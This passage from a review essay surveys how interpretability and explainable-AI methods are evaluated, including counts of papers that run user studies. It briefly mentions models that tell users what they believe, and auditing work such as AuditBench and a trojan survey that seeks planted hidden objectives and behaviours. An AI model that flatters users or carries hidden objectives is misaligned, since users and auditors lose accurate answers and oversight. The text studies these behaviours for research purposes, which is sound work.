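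Marks took a position between these. Marks doubted that a detailed and complete account of a model is much more valuable than a rough one, and thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough accounts should be useful already. But Marks thought researchers had chosen tasks badly. In Marks's view, interpretability is most likely to help when nobody can collect data that separates a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes may give the same answers as one that gives the answer its user believes. Marks admitted that in an earlier test of this idea, removing gender bias from a classifier, simply deleting gendered words worked well.

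Orgad and colleagues offered a broader standard in May 2026. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings change what people decide outside interpretability. They rate research on two scales: how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. The audience can be a developer who edits a model, a doctor who overrules one, or a regulator. They accept Bau's case for exploration and don't think all research has to be actionable, but they want everyone to keep track of which findings lead to action.

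The scheme is useful, but Orgad and colleagues apply it generously. They give the AlphaZero experiment the highest rating for both precision and testing, even though it had only four players and no comparison group.

Orgad and colleagues agree with Doshi-Velez and Kim that without clear criteria, researchers may prefer methods that appeal to intuition over methods that work. They say they differ by focusing on the specific decisions and interventions that a finding makes possible. This is hardly a difference when a doctor uses an explanation, because Doshi-Velez and Kim already wanted to count the errors that the doctor catches. It matters more when a developer uses a finding to change the model itself. In that case nobody else has to understand the explanation, and Orgad and colleagues require explanations to be understandable mainly when they are meant for people who use a model.

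Orgad and colleagues also want a different baseline. They would compare an interpretability method with prompting or fine-tuning, which may involve no explanation, to find out whether an explanation was needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim would compare an explanation with one that a person wrote, to find out how good the explanation is.

### Real tasks without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation differ in whether people take part and whether the task is the real one or a substitute. These two choices allow four combinations, and the 2017 paper named all of them except an automatic test on a real task.

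| | Real task, or close to it | Simplified or substitute task |
|---|---|---|
| **People take part** | *Application-grounded:* the auditing game with four teams | *Human-grounded:* Casper and colleagues' survey about trojans |
| **No people** | *Unnamed in 2017:* Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues | *Functionally-grounded:* Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features |

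Smith and colleagues' experiment fits the unnamed category best, since companies want to detect harmful prompts. The other three fit less clearly. Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy for usefulness, few people need a model to mention a bridge in unrelated answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agent looks for planted behaviours. The human auditing game also had a planted objective, but its teams did nearly the same work as auditors of a real model. Chen and Talwalkar's automatic screening of explanations for fraud analysts also belongs in the unnamed category.

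Automatic tests on real tasks take few resources to run, are repeatable, and are hard to pass with an explanation that only looks good. But they measure usefulness, not interpretability in the 2017 sense. A linear probe that nobody can read scores higher than a list of 20 named features if it predicts better, because the names don't affect the score.

These tests also tend to favour the baselines, as we would expect from Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness. A researcher who can label 4,046 prompts as harmful or harmless has already specified most of the problem, and can train a classifier directly on those labels. If autoencoders lose to that classifier, that is strong evidence against using them as detectors, but much weaker evidence about whether they help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

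Auditing is closer to that situation, so *AuditBench* is the more worrying result for interpretability. The agent didn't know which behaviour to look for, and it still did best with tools that don't examine the model's internals. But it also interpreted some of the evidence poorly. A programmer who saw features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems might have asked the model to solve one. Researchers would have to give human auditors the same features to find out whether they would use them better.

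## How often papers test explanations with people

An experiment with human auditors takes more time and money than one with an AI agent, and most papers on explanations don't include experiments with people. Estimates of the share that do range from 0.7% to 22%, and are higher in one branch of medicine. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different sets of papers.

### New methods at twelve conferences

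Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 606 papers with a word such as "explain" or "interpretable" in the title. After they removed companion papers, such as those from workshops, and papers that weren't about explaining a machine learning model, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. They read the main text of these 312, but not the appendices, to find out how the inventors had evaluated their methods.

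Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts in a real application, or roughly 16 papers (about 5% of the total).

### A search of 18,254 papers

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers from the past decade. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They removed 16 that were off topic.

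Three people scored each paper. They found that 128 had tested explanations with people, which is 54% of the remaining 237 and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The 0.7% figure is based on counting every paper without one of the required phrases as a paper without a test. But authors don't always mention an experiment in the abstract. The search phrases also pair "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not with "study", so the search would usually miss an abstract that mentions only "a user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. The original 18,254 presumably also include many papers that only apply an existing explanation method to new data.

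Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7%. There is some evidence that the search missed many papers. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share would be 3.3%.

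The 54% is more interesting than the 0.7% because it means that nearly half of the papers that used terms for human testing in the title or abstract contained no such test. But a term like "human feedback" can also describe how developers trained a model, so not all of these authors claimed to have tested anything.

### Claims at machine learning conferences

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The papers were from 2023 and 2024, though the table also lists ICLR 2025. Based on the model's answers, 11% of the papers claimed a user study, 4% claimed to simulate one, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 77% proposed a new method as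 their main contribution.

To check the model, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. They drew these checks from all 20 questions, so the one about user studies may have come up once or not at all. If the model wrongly answered "yes" to that question for one paper in ten, those errors would account for nearly all of the 11%. The model probably did better than that, since authors who run a user study usually mention it plainly.

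User studies are half as common in this count as in Nauta and colleagues', but the difference seems to come largely from the choice of conferences. Nauta and colleagues' twelve conferences included CVPR, on computer vision, and ACL, on language. When Moshkovitz and colleagues had the model answer the same questions about papers from the 2025 meetings of those two conferences, it found user studies in 19% and 20%.

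### Cancer scans

Medical researchers involve people more often. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to images such as CT scans and mammograms. In 193 of them, the researchers validated the explanations in some way. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users, and another 74 mixed several kinds of validation, some of which may also have involved people. So between 28% and 48% of all the studies involved people in validating the explanations.

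Only 10 relied on quantitative metrics. At the machine learning conferences, by contrast, faithfulness tests were about five times as common as user studies. Researchers may use whatever is easiest to get, which is radiologists in a hospital and computers in a machine learning laboratory. The medical figure also overstates the testing, because a radiologist who agrees that a heat map highlights the tumour has confirmed only that the map is plausible.

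The counts therefore answer different questions:

| Count | Papers | Share involving people | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | 22% | How often inventors tested their method with people |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mentioned explainable AI | 0.7% | A minimum for the literature as a whole |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three conferences | 11% | How often machine learning researchers claim a user study |
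| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer scans | 28–48% | How often researchers in this field consulted experts or users |

### How good the user studies are

Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies they analysed fell short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or use of placebo explanations. Most also used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to the real ones.

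The second fraud experiment shows why the missing comparisons matter. The score raised accuracy just as much without an explanation or with a placebo as it did with a SHAP explanation. If the researchers had compared the data alone only against the score with a SHAP explanation, the result would have looked like a success for SHAP.

Suh and colleagues found more basic problems in their 128 papers. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some studies had only two or three experts. Many used college students to test systems meant for people such as pilots or doctors. Some researchers just asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others used a binary forced choice that the new explanation was almost certain to win, because the alternative was obviously worse, with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

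*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of user studies, lists similar gaps, including studies that don't report how familiar participants were with AI and studies that don't specify their measures. The share of papers with an informative test must therefore be well below the share with any test.

### How researchers check explanations in their own projects

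Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods, about 70% of them in academia. They asked how each person had checked that the explanations in a recent project were correct, and people could give more than one answer:

| Check | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
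| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Didn't check, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 |
| Didn't check and weren't sure | 3 |

Nauta and colleagues describe a flaw in the most popular check. If a model has learned something wrong, a faithful explanation of that mistake will look wrong too. For example, one model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. An expert who rejected an explanation for showing this would have rejected an accurate description of the model.

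Fifteen people said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. They conclude that practitioners ignore automatic metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter in practice. The survey is poor evidence for this, since metrics were almost as popular as sanity checks and three times as popular as user studies.

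### Why tests with people are rare

The usual explanation, which Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest on anecdotal evidence, is that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive than other tests. That is surely true of experiments with professionals, which is why Chen and Talwalkar want to screen explanations with software first. It is less convincing for simplified tasks. Chang and colleagues' word-intrusion puzzles cost about a cent each, and researchers who retrain networks from scratch to score a saliency map already spend a good deal. The harder part may be designing a good experiment and getting an ethics board to approve it, which few machine learning researchers have learned to do.

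Incentives probably matter more. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) argues that the publishing culture often discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain nothing new. This is consistent with Nauta and colleagues' count, in which only 49 of 361 papers applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one. Srinivas writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the team behind the 2026 count had noticed an "overwhelming number" of papers proposing new methods before they began it. They want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

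If researchers struggle to publish failures, the published user studies will also make explanations look more helpful than they are.

Inventors rarely add even a small test to their own papers, and incentives don't explain why. Some think they don't need one. Suh and colleagues found that some authors considered their method explainable by design, or obviously intuitive because its explanations were short or in plain language. This belief could explain many of the missing tests, since half of the 617 conference papers were mainly about models that their authors called interpretable by construction. The apartment experiments give reason to doubt it, because people who could see a simple model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes.

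Others object to user studies as such. Nauta and colleagues collect several objections, including the low pay on crowdsourcing platforms and the risk that testing a promising idea too early may lead researchers to abandon it. The most serious is that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so user studies penalise methods that reflect the network more accurately. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to have people judge faithfulness, but it applies less to studies that measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation.

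Moshkovitz and colleagues also missed some user studies because they didn't count papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. Rong and colleagues drew their 97 papers from both fields. One community could reasonably invent methods and leave the testing to the other, as long as the inventors read the results and drop the methods that fail.

### Research that may not need a user study

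Some papers don't need a user study. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked only that the test match the claim. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue that user studies suit the presentation of an explanation, while the mechanism that generates it needs separate, mostly algorithmic validation. Moshkovitz and colleagues largely exempt research on models' internals if its main goal is scientific understanding. Orgad and colleagues likewise don't require all research to be actionable.

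The exemption is sensible, but it explains little of the shortage. About 19% of the 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Suppose that none of them had a user study and that all of them deserve the exemption. The share among the remaining papers, starting from the unrounded 10.6%, would be

10.6 / (100 − 19.3) = 13%

Another 31% were mainly about concepts, including the features of sparse autoencoders. Exempting all of those as well, and assuming that the two groups don't overlap, gives

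10.6 / (100 − 19.3 − 31.0) = 21%

So even on the most generous assumptions, about four in five of the other papers had no user study.

In 76% of the papers, researchers also claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit beyond understanding, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. They can show some of these benefits without participants, for example by removing a bad feature and measuring whether the model improves. The 11% therefore understates how often researchers test whether explanations are useful, though not how often they test whether people can use them.

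The exemption also doesn't cover claims that people can understand what researchers find inside a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise papers whose authors extract "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept. Authors who use that phrase could start by testing the concepts with people outside their team.
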